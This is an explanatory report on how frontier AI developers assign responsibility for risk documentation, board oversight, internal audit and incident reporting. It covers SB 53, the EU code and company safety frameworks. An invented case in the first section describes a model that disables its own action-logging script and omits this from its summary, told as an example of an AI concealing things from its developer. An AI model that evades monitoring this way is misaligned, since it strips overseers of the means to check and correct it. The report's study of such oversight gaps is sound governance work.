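# How frontier AI companies divide responsibility for risk documentation, board oversight and incident records

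## What frontier AI companies must put on record, and who inside them does it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Until 2025, these companies largely decided for themselves how much to write down about the dangers of their models and whom to show it to. They now have transparency duties, which are legal duties or formal commitments to publish information about risk, file it with an authority, or keep it for inspection. These duties fall on the company as a whole, but the information is spread among engineers, safety researchers, lawyers and managers.

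The US state laws cover severe dangers, which they call catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, systemic risk, covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Neither term covers a chatbot that gives one customer bad medical advice.

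### Where the duties come from

Five texts create most of these duties, and none is older than July 2025.

- The European Union's code of practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 with enforcement set to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
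- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) sets out.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report incidents from 1 January 2027, in the summary of the law firm Davis Polk.
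- The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.
- In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

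The accord has the least legal force of the five. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it.

The state laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the power to check. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The documents regulators read are therefore the product of a company's internal process, and anything that falls between two departments' responsibilities can easily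 be left out.

### Four kinds of record

The safety framework is a company's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. California law calls it a frontier AI framework, and the EU code calls it a Safety and Security Framework. It covers all of the company's frontier models and deals mostly with procedure: which capabilities would count as dangerous, which safeguards then apply, who reviews them before a release, and how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also comply with the framework it has written, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This affects how the framework is drafted, because a sentence that a safety researcher meant as an aspiration can become a legal obligation.

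A model report, also called a transparency report, system card, risk report or Safety and Security Model Report, among other names, documents one model's risks, tests and safeguards. California requires it by the time a company releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the basics, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The EU version is more detailed and goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

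In California, a model report is due when a developer releases a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A company may use a new model in its own work for months before then, to write code or run experiments, without owing a model report. A third record, the summary of risk from internal use, covers this stage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the duty covers "any" assessment, it presupposes that somebody has made one.

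The incident record is a company's internal file on a harmful or dangerous event, and the company uses it to write any report to an authority. The report can be very short. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The file may hold system logs, transcripts of the model's work, staff messages, competing explanations and a note of who decided what. Most files will probably never lead to a report in California, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened, such as a death or injury after somebody steals model weights. The fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its own developer, can apply before anyone is hurt.

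### Publishing, filing and keeping

A company publishes a record by putting it on its website for anyone to read. It files a record in confidence by sending it to an authority that will not normally release it. California, for example, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act. A company keeps a record by holding it internally, where outsiders see it only if they have the right to inspect it and ask to. The same facts usually end up in more than one of these places. SB 53 divides a large developer's records as follows.

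| Record | Published | Filed in confidence | Kept inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The framework, with redactions where the law allows them | Nothing | The redacted passages, for five years |
| Model report | Summaries of assessments and results | Nothing | The redacted passages, for five years; the full assessments, with no set period |
| Incident record | Nothing by the company; anonymized totals from Cal OES each year, starting in 2027 | A report within 15 days of discovery | The full file, with no set period |
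| Internal-use summary | Nothing | The summary, quarterly or on the company's stated schedule | The full assessment, with no set period |

The statute's requirements are most limited in the last column. Its five-year rule covers only what a company has redacted from a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Under the EU code, companies keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years and incident reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. A company subject to all three may well find it simplest to keep everything for the longest period, though SB 53 alone would not require it to.

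The versions also have to agree. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If the public model report describes a safeguard as reliable while the incident file records several failures, the company has a problem, even if different people wrote the two documents. Comparing the versions is tedious, and a company can easily fail to assign anyone to do it.

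### Who knows what

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance practices, but lets the company decide which departments do this work. Signatories of the EU code commit to slightly more, because they also assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Job titles differ between companies, and one person at a smaller company may do two of the jobs, but the functions are fairly easy to tell apart.

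Research and engineering staff train and run the models. They know what a model did on a given day, which version did it, and what had changed since the day before. Much of this reaches a formal document only if somebody asks. The group's top manager, such as a head of research, is usually a risk owner, a person answerable for a risk because their own work creates it.

The safety team designs and interprets the tests for dangerous capabilities and behavior, and knows best how far to trust a result. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the skill out, and the score alone does not show which. Security staff know who had access to the model weights, which systems a model could reach from where it was running, and whether an intruder has been inside the network. An odd action that would be a research finding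 in a model with no network connection may be an emergency if the model can reach the company's servers.

Lawyers work out what the company's duties are. They know what the words of each statute cover, what the company has already told a regulator or a court, and which passages it may redact. Compliance staff make sure people carry out those duties. They keep the calendar of deadlines, match each promise in the framework to a named person, and collect proof that it was kept. They are often the first to notice that a promised review did not take place, but they may not know whether the omission was dangerous.

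Internal audit is separate from all of these. It is part of the company but reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. It provides assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that risk controls are adequate and working. An auditor might pick ten model releases and ask to see the signed safety review for each. This shows whether people follow the written procedure, which nobody else is well placed to know. The auditor can't tell whether the reviews were any good, however, unless the audit team includes someone who understands the tests.

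Executives see the release schedule, the budget and what competitors are doing, and they have the power to delay a launch. The board of directors can question and replace the executives, but most of what it knows about a model comes from the people it oversees. SB 53 provides another source of information by requiring large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report.

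According to Mascellino, the White House accord arranges similar functions in four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all the others. The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The arrangement resembles the three lines model, familiar from banking, which divides roles between those who create and manage a risk, those who support and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both.

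### An invented case

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased model to maintain its own training software. On day 0, an engineer notices that the model, while speeding up a slow job, has switched off a script that logs the model's actions. The model's summary of its work does not mention this. That day, the engineer turns the script back on and files a short note under "logging fault".

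On day 3 a safety researcher finds the note and reads the full transcript. One explanation is that the script was slowing the job down and the model left a minor change out of its summary without meaning to hide it. The other is that the model concealed the change. The researcher runs the same task 40 times and sees the same omission in six runs. In all six, the script would have recorded something the model had been told to avoid. By day 9 the researcher thinks concealment is more likely.

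The file now goes to a lawyer, who has to compare it with the fourth kind of critical safety incident in SB 53. To qualify, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. No one person can establish all three conditions. The researcher can address whether the model was deceptive. The engineer can confirm that the first event happened in ordinary work. The 40 later runs were a test designed to provoke the behavior, so they help explain the incident but don't count as incidents themselves. Whether catastrophic risk rose materially depends on the model's capabilities, which the safety team knows, and on what the model could have reached with the log switched off. Only the security team knows that, and nobody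 has asked them yet.

The reporting deadlines depend on when the company is considered to have known about the incident. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, but SB 53 does not define the word. Illinois allows 72 hours from the time the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York's window is also 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the engineer's note counts as the company's knowledge, the Illinois period ends on day 3 and California's on day 15. If the periods start with the researcher's conclusion, Illinois's ends on day 12 and California's on day 24. The later start seems the more natural reading, since the engineer thought it was a logging fault. But a company whose engineers label everything a fault would then have longer to report than one whose engineers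 are alert, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. The National Law Review advises companies to set up internal escalation procedures for these deadlines. In this case, the procedure would have to get the engineer's note to someone who can interpret it within hours.

On day 11 an executive receives a two-page memo and a draft report. SB 53 does not require an executive's signature, but someone with authority has to approve a statement the company will have to stand behind. The executive has not read the transcript and could not easily judge it. The memo describes the behavior as "possibly deceptive" and the added risk as "limited". "Possibly deceptive" is the researcher's wording after a manager softened it once. The lawyer chose "limited" based on an answer security sent that morning, which covered only one of the two networks the model could use.

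If the executive decides the event is not reportable, Cal OES receives no incident report. The event is still relevant to the next internal-use summary, and to the model report if the company later releases the model. Different people may write those two documents months apart, and what they include will depend on whether the incident file is still titled "logging fault".

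## The three lines model and internal audit, from 2022

In the invented case, somebody at the company knew each fact about the logging script, but nobody had the job of putting them together. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes the general problem. AI companies have to manage the risks of their systems, but it is not always clear who is responsible. It could be the researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department, or a governance team. Schuett proposed the three lines model as an answer, using its older name, "three lines of defense". The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, had dropped "of defense" when it revised the model in 2020.

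The model's origins are unclear. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, suggested something similar in 1999, and a British regulator was probably among the first to use the term, in 2003. Supervisors began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread risk management failures had helped cause. It has since spread beyond banks. Schuett (2023), the journal version of *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organization followed the model. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the smaller AI labs had adopted it.

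### Which team goes in which line

Schuett matched each line to teams that an AI company already has or could set up.

| Line | Job | Teams | Reports to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Build models and products, and manage the risks of doing so | Research and product teams, up to the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer | The chief executive and the board |
| Second | Advise the first line, and monitor and challenge how it manages risk | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance team | The chief executive; the chief risk officer also reports to the board's risk committee |
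| Third | Check the work of the other two | Internal audit team under a chief audit executive | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Research and product teams do most of the practical work. They look for ways a model could cause harm, run tests to estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and then retrain the model or restrict access to it. At a research lab, the most junior risk owner is the lead researcher on a project. Above them are the managers of research areas, and one executive is responsible for everything. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's role between two people because that dilutes responsibility.

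The risk management team helps these managers and also questions their work. It might write the template for a risk assessment, train researchers to use it, and later challenge an assessment that looks too optimistic. Lawyers who only give advice do the same kind of work. But if the company makes them responsible for meeting a legal duty, such as filing an incident report on time, they own that risk and belong in the first line.

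Safety researchers are harder to place. Schuett's sample organization chart puts a head of alignment, whose team works on making models behave as intended, in the first line under the chief scientific officer. A technical safety team could instead take on the second line's role of challenging the first, but Schuett notes that such teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and thinks companies should arguably not give it to them. As a result, the people best able to judge a test for dangerous capabilities work for the executive whose models they are testing, and the risk managers who should challenge them may not understand the test.

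Internal auditors interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, check policies for flaws and sometimes hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Their main audience is the board's audit committee, whose members are mostly part-time directors. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive advises it on how reliable that assessment is.

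Schuett expects the mapping to reveal several kinds of gap: a risk may have no owner, two teams may each assume the other is dealing with it, or its owner may lack the time, information or expertise to manage it. One way to find unowned risks is to list every risk along with who owns it, who challenges the owner, and when an auditor last reviewed it. In the invented case, someone in research would probably have owned the risk that a model switches off its own monitoring, but "what an unmonitored model could reach" might well have had no owner. The list would not show that an owner is overstretched, so an auditor would have to talk to people to find that gap.

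The same list shows duplicated work, where two teams run nearly identical checks. Schuett considers this a minor problem for catastrophic risks, where a company should accept some waste to avoid a gap. Schuett supposes that gaps contributed to some of the moderate and severe cases in a public database of AI incidents, but concedes that there is no public data on how common gaps are.

### What the companies lacked

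Schuett (2023) then made a separate case for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, later revised for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Schuett found that frontier developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or the three lines model. It was unclear whether they had any central team for risk as a whole. Schuett relied on public information, so companies may have had some of these under other names.

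One reason to want auditors is that the people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and they have an interest in a quick release. Another is that safety frameworks commonly promise a pause if safeguards are inadequate, and a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. An internal auditor could attend the meeting where the team discusses its test results and later check whether the company followed its framework. Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from worried employees, though this is not a usual part of their work.

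Boards have their own reasons to want an internal audit function. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, they reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Internal audit exists to solve that problem, although Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what it would have changed in this case.

Ben Robinson and James Ginns developed the argument in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* (2024). Ginns had commented on Schuett's article, so the two works are not fully independent. *GPT-4o*, a post in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, contains that chatbot's summary of the report, which is a reasonable guide to the main points but a poor one to the details. According to the summary, the main finding was "ad hoc and fragmented" risk management. Companies had reportedly made progress with safety evaluations and with policies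 that tie safeguards to capability, but had not combined them into one system for governing risk.

Robinson and Ginns recommended a central risk team under a chief risk officer, written statements of how much risk a company will accept, and outside audits of the whole process. They also paid more attention than Schuett had to whether staff feel safe reporting concerns. Schuett's article on the three lines dealt with voluntary adoption. In a larger change, Robinson and Ginns suggested that governments require risk management offices, internal audit, a yearly statement of resilience and protected channels for speaking up. California's SB 53 now requires such a channel but not internal audit.

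### What internal auditors would examine

Neither Schuett nor, judging by the summary, Robinson and Ginns explained in much detail how an AI company should run internal audit from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, partly to help companies that have signed the EU code, which asks them to assign responsibility for assurance. They work for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a London organization. They compare design options using auditing standards and examples from other industries, but have not observed an audit team at an AI developer.

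Audit planning begins with a list of the company's most serious risks. Suppose one of them is that an outsider uses a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The chief audit executive traces how that could happen and marks each point where the company could stop it. The company could recognize the model's hacking ability before release, block harmful answers, detect misuse, contain an attack in progress, or decide not to release the model. Each of these is a possible subject for an audit. The chief audit executive puts the most important ones into a plan for roughly the next 12 months, which the board approves.

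Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels and rate each one, along with a combination of all three.

| Level | Typical question | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | Fast | High | High |
| System | Would monitoring catch misuse, and could staff contain it? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
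| Governance | Do the right people approve releases, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Do technical and governance findings agree? | Slowly | High | Medium |

A model-level audit examines the source of the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists, it can delay a release, and its findings lose value whenever someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. It also does not address theft of the model weights. A system-level audit covers theft, access controls, logging and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills for it. They can establish whether the company would notice an attempt to bypass its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

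Governance-level audits are cheap because they consist mainly of interviews and reading documents, but they can miss problems in an organization that looks well run on paper. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency. Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it left a known vulnerability unpatched, which attackers used in a huge data breach in 2017.

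Gomez and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgment, not on measured audits. The order is plausible, but the rating for the combined audit seems generous, because adding a governance review does not keep an old test of hacking ability current. At best, auditors working on the slower-moving levels may notice that the test is out of date.

### Who does the work, and what they may see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or keep a small internal team that brings in specialists. In-house auditors know how the company works and can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not see them as independent. Drawing auditors from the safety team brings in expertise but can leave people auditing controls they recently helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period. An outside firm is quick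 to set up and looks more independent, though less so if it also sells the company consulting or software. The company must also share its most sensitive information with the firm, or the firm must work without it.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the shared arrangement, in which an in-house chief audit executive would be responsible for the audit plan and report to the board, and outside specialists would help with the hardest reviews. The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

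Staffing matters partly because it affects what the auditors may see. The paper uses four classes of information, taken from Homewood and colleagues' earlier work on outside compliance reviews.

| Class | Examples | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organization charts, policies, board minutes | Low | They cannot plan properly or check who holds authority |
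| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | They can compare controls only with general policies |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, staff messages | Medium to high | They cannot tell whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results | Highest | They cannot audit models, and system audits become much weaker |

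Auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that works in practice. They can judge the design from structural and procedural documents, but to judge whether the control works they need operational information, and for automated controls technical information as well. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that people had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. If a company withholds too much information, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker statement that makes clear what they could not check. A board that reads only the conclusion could easily miss that the assurance is limited.

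The paper includes an invented audit finding about incident records. In it, auditors find that the company's incident logs don't keep enough of each conversation to show what went wrong, because a routine deletion rule removed the data before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. Reading a policy document alone probably wouldn't reveal this problem, so someone would have to open an old incident file and try to reconstruct the event.

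### A yearly audit and a release every 110 days

Auditors commonly review high-risk areas once a year and lower-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues also cite a figure from the research group Epoch AI of one major model release roughly every 110 days. Applied to a single company, that is about 3.3 releases a year.

Suppose a company releases a new model every 110 days, and auditors review its dangerous-capability tests once a year. In the best case, the auditors finish on the day a model is released, and their review covers that model. The next model comes out 110 days later, so for the remaining 255 days of the year, or 70% of it, the auditors have not examined the company's newest model. If they finish halfway between two releases, the next model comes out after 55 days and the share rises to 85%.

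Quarterly audits would come about 91 days apart, often enough to reach every model while it was still the newest. But a formal audit can take several weeks of preparation, interviews and writing, and much of that work falls on the safety staff being audited. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and the period after a serious incident. They also suggest rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. A rapid review that began on release day would finish after 38% to 51% of the 110 days had passed.

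Audits at the other levels go out of date much more slowly. A company usually doesn't change who may approve a release from one model to the next, so a yearly governance audit can remain useful through three or four releases. Even at the model level, audit results can last longer if auditors examine how the company chooses and runs its tests, since a team is likely to reuse much of its method on the next model.

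Software could run some checks continuously, such as whether logging is on or who has access to the weights. This would take little staff time once it was working, but the software is expensive to build and would itself need auditing. Revising the audit plan takes far fewer resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues recommend doing it at set intervals, such as every quarter. They give the example of a plan written in the summer of 2025, whose view of the threat would have been outdated by November. In August, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans were still closely directing its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

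### How well the case holds up

The evidence that the three lines model works is thin, even in banking. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, keeps boards better informed or improves compliance, and quotes two reviews that reached similar conclusions. Companies cannot easily run a controlled trial on their own structure, and they apply the model in such different ways that comparisons between them mean little. The model is popular but has failed to prevent some scandals and crises, and both facts are weak evidence of how well it works.

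Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units reported a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and managers may misjudge how much risk has changed. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But fraud and weak accounting controls are familiar problems with established remedies, while an auditor at an AI company may have to judge a test for a capability that no earlier model had. Schuett accepts that results from other industries may not carry over, and says the argument for AI companies rests on "abstract plausibility considerations".

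Internal audit adds bureaucracy. Schuett acknowledges that researchers may find auditors annoying, and that an audit of GPT-4 before its release in 2023 might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. Schuett replies that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example supports careful launches in general, but an auditor concerned with catastrophic risk would have had little reason to check a chatbot for factual errors.

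Adding layers can also make everyone feel less responsible. Schuett quotes a criticism of the model from banking: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Risk managers may not realize that they see only what the research teams choose to show them. Schuett replies that these problems come from how companies apply the model, and that companies also need able, willing staff. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test because a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation.

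Internal auditors' independence may be harder to secure at a frontier developer than at a bank. Gomez and colleagues describe frontier developers as fast-moving and founder-led. Schuett concedes that senior managers everywhere find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside auditors and independent red teams as a complement. Neither paper fully resolves the problem, because internal auditors are protected by reporting to the board, and that protection is weaker where a founder has great influence over the board.

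Few people have experience in both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing outside specialists, which would give more people access to sensitive material. To limit that risk, they would give each auditor only the information the task requires and keep the most dangerous material in secure rooms with no outside network connection. OpenAI set a precedent for restricted access when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, read the private reasoning of two models for a fixed period and at a limited rate. That arrangement served one narrow study, and a permanent audit team would need similar arrangements for many systems at once.

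### Whether any developer has one

The large technology companies have internal auditors. Schuett cites the public filings of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, but says such teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society. The smaller labs usually had no internal audit team.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored five companies in July 2025 on whether they had an internal audit function involved in AI governance. One received 25% and the other four zero. All five received zero on whether they had a central risk function. The scores appear to come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a zero on SaferAI's scale means the framework does not mention the practice. A company could therefore have internal auditors and still score zero.

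In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still lacked independent oversight, and Gomez and colleagues saw little sign that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance, as opposed to testing particular models. On this evidence, no frontier developer clearly had an internal audit function for catastrophic risk by the end of 2025, and it is uncertain whether any has set one up since. The internal teams promised under the White House accord would count as internal audit only if they report to the board.

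OpenAI has moved away from the second line of the three lines model. Schuett had singled out its Preparedness team as a rare example of a dedicated risk team at an AI lab. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to senior staff in other groups, according to Goryachev (2026), who relays a report in the *Financial Times*. If those groups also build the AI models, the same managers now create the risks and assess them. OpenAI made the change while preparing to sell shares to the public. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, so OpenAI may gain an audit team, but that team could spend most of its time on the company's accounts.

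## Officers and committees in voluntary safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, two years before California passed a law requiring one. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks and to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying them out. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR found that all twelve frameworks included some form of accountability.

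The companies mostly gave this work to their own executives and to internal committees. The table shows how the three best-known frameworks divide it.

| Task | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepares the risk assessment | Staff experts on each subject | Staff who test the model; OpenAI names no team | Staff who analyze the model, with outside experts as needed |
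| May challenge it | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | A council of senior staff |
| Decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A council of senior staff, for models with dangerous capabilities |
| Hears afterwards | The board, the company's trust and at least 200 employees | The board's safety committee, and employees who ask | Governments, if a model poses a serious danger that the company has not dealt with |

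### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and it has kept the post since. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held it first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity, and Anthropic began hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work. Both officers helped run the part of the company that builds the models, so in the three lines model they would be the most senior risk owners.

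Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and receives reports of violations. Employees can instead report violations to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and complaints about the officer must reach at least one board member.

Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, staff would write a report arguing that a model was still far enough from a dangerous level of capability, and colleagues and outside experts would criticize the report. The second rewrite, in February 2026, replaced these reports with a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models Anthropic has released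 and some used only internally. Anthropic has revised this version four times, and on 2 December it still listed the July revision, version 3.4, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

At Anthropic today, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other employees then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

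As an exception, Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. Requiring higher approval here is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a competitor.

The timing of Risk Reports weakens the feedback procedure. Anthropic no longer ties these reports, its main risk documents, to each release, so it may release several models between two of them. It must publish a separate analysis if one of those models is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but the policy applies the feedback procedure only to Risk Reports. Staff may well criticize the separate analysis too, but Anthropic has not promised that they will or that the board will see their criticism.

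### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

In 2023 OpenAI had a fairly clear chain of responsibility. Its Preparedness team tested models and wrote reports. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which a Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and sends them to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, appointed the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership made the decision, but the board could overrule Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023). OpenAI published this plan a month after its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman.

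The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the Safety Advisory Group and preserves the board's power to reverse a decision, but it drops the promise to send every report to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from leadership. A director who wants to read an assessment may therefore have to know that it exists and ask for it.

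OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains test results and anything that should affect their interpretation. If a model crosses a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It also decides whether the framework covers borderline models.

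OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, makes every final decision and formally accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group is therefore advisory, and the chief executive could release a model against its advice unless the board intervened.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does not name the team that writes the two reports, and by the summer of 2026 it was hard to tell from outside who did. OpenAI denies the August report that it dissolved the Preparedness team, but it does not deny that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.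 If so, the people judging these risks share a manager who is responsible for safety, and the change looks less serious than first reported. OpenAI's statement does not make clear who combines their separate judgments into one.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 version, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest danger level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI apparently handled its most dangerous model so far under rules written for weaker ones, with additional safeguards.

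OpenAI has since made some of its formal judgments earlier. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

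### Google DeepMind and four others

In its first framework, Google DeepMind largely left open who makes decisions. In its second, from February 2025, it named three bodies that could make them: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025.

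The procedure depends on Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model comes close to one, staff write a response plan, and an appropriate council reviews and approves it. If the model has reached the level, the company will not make it generally available until a council accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. It gave the three councils as examples, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which one will handle a given model.

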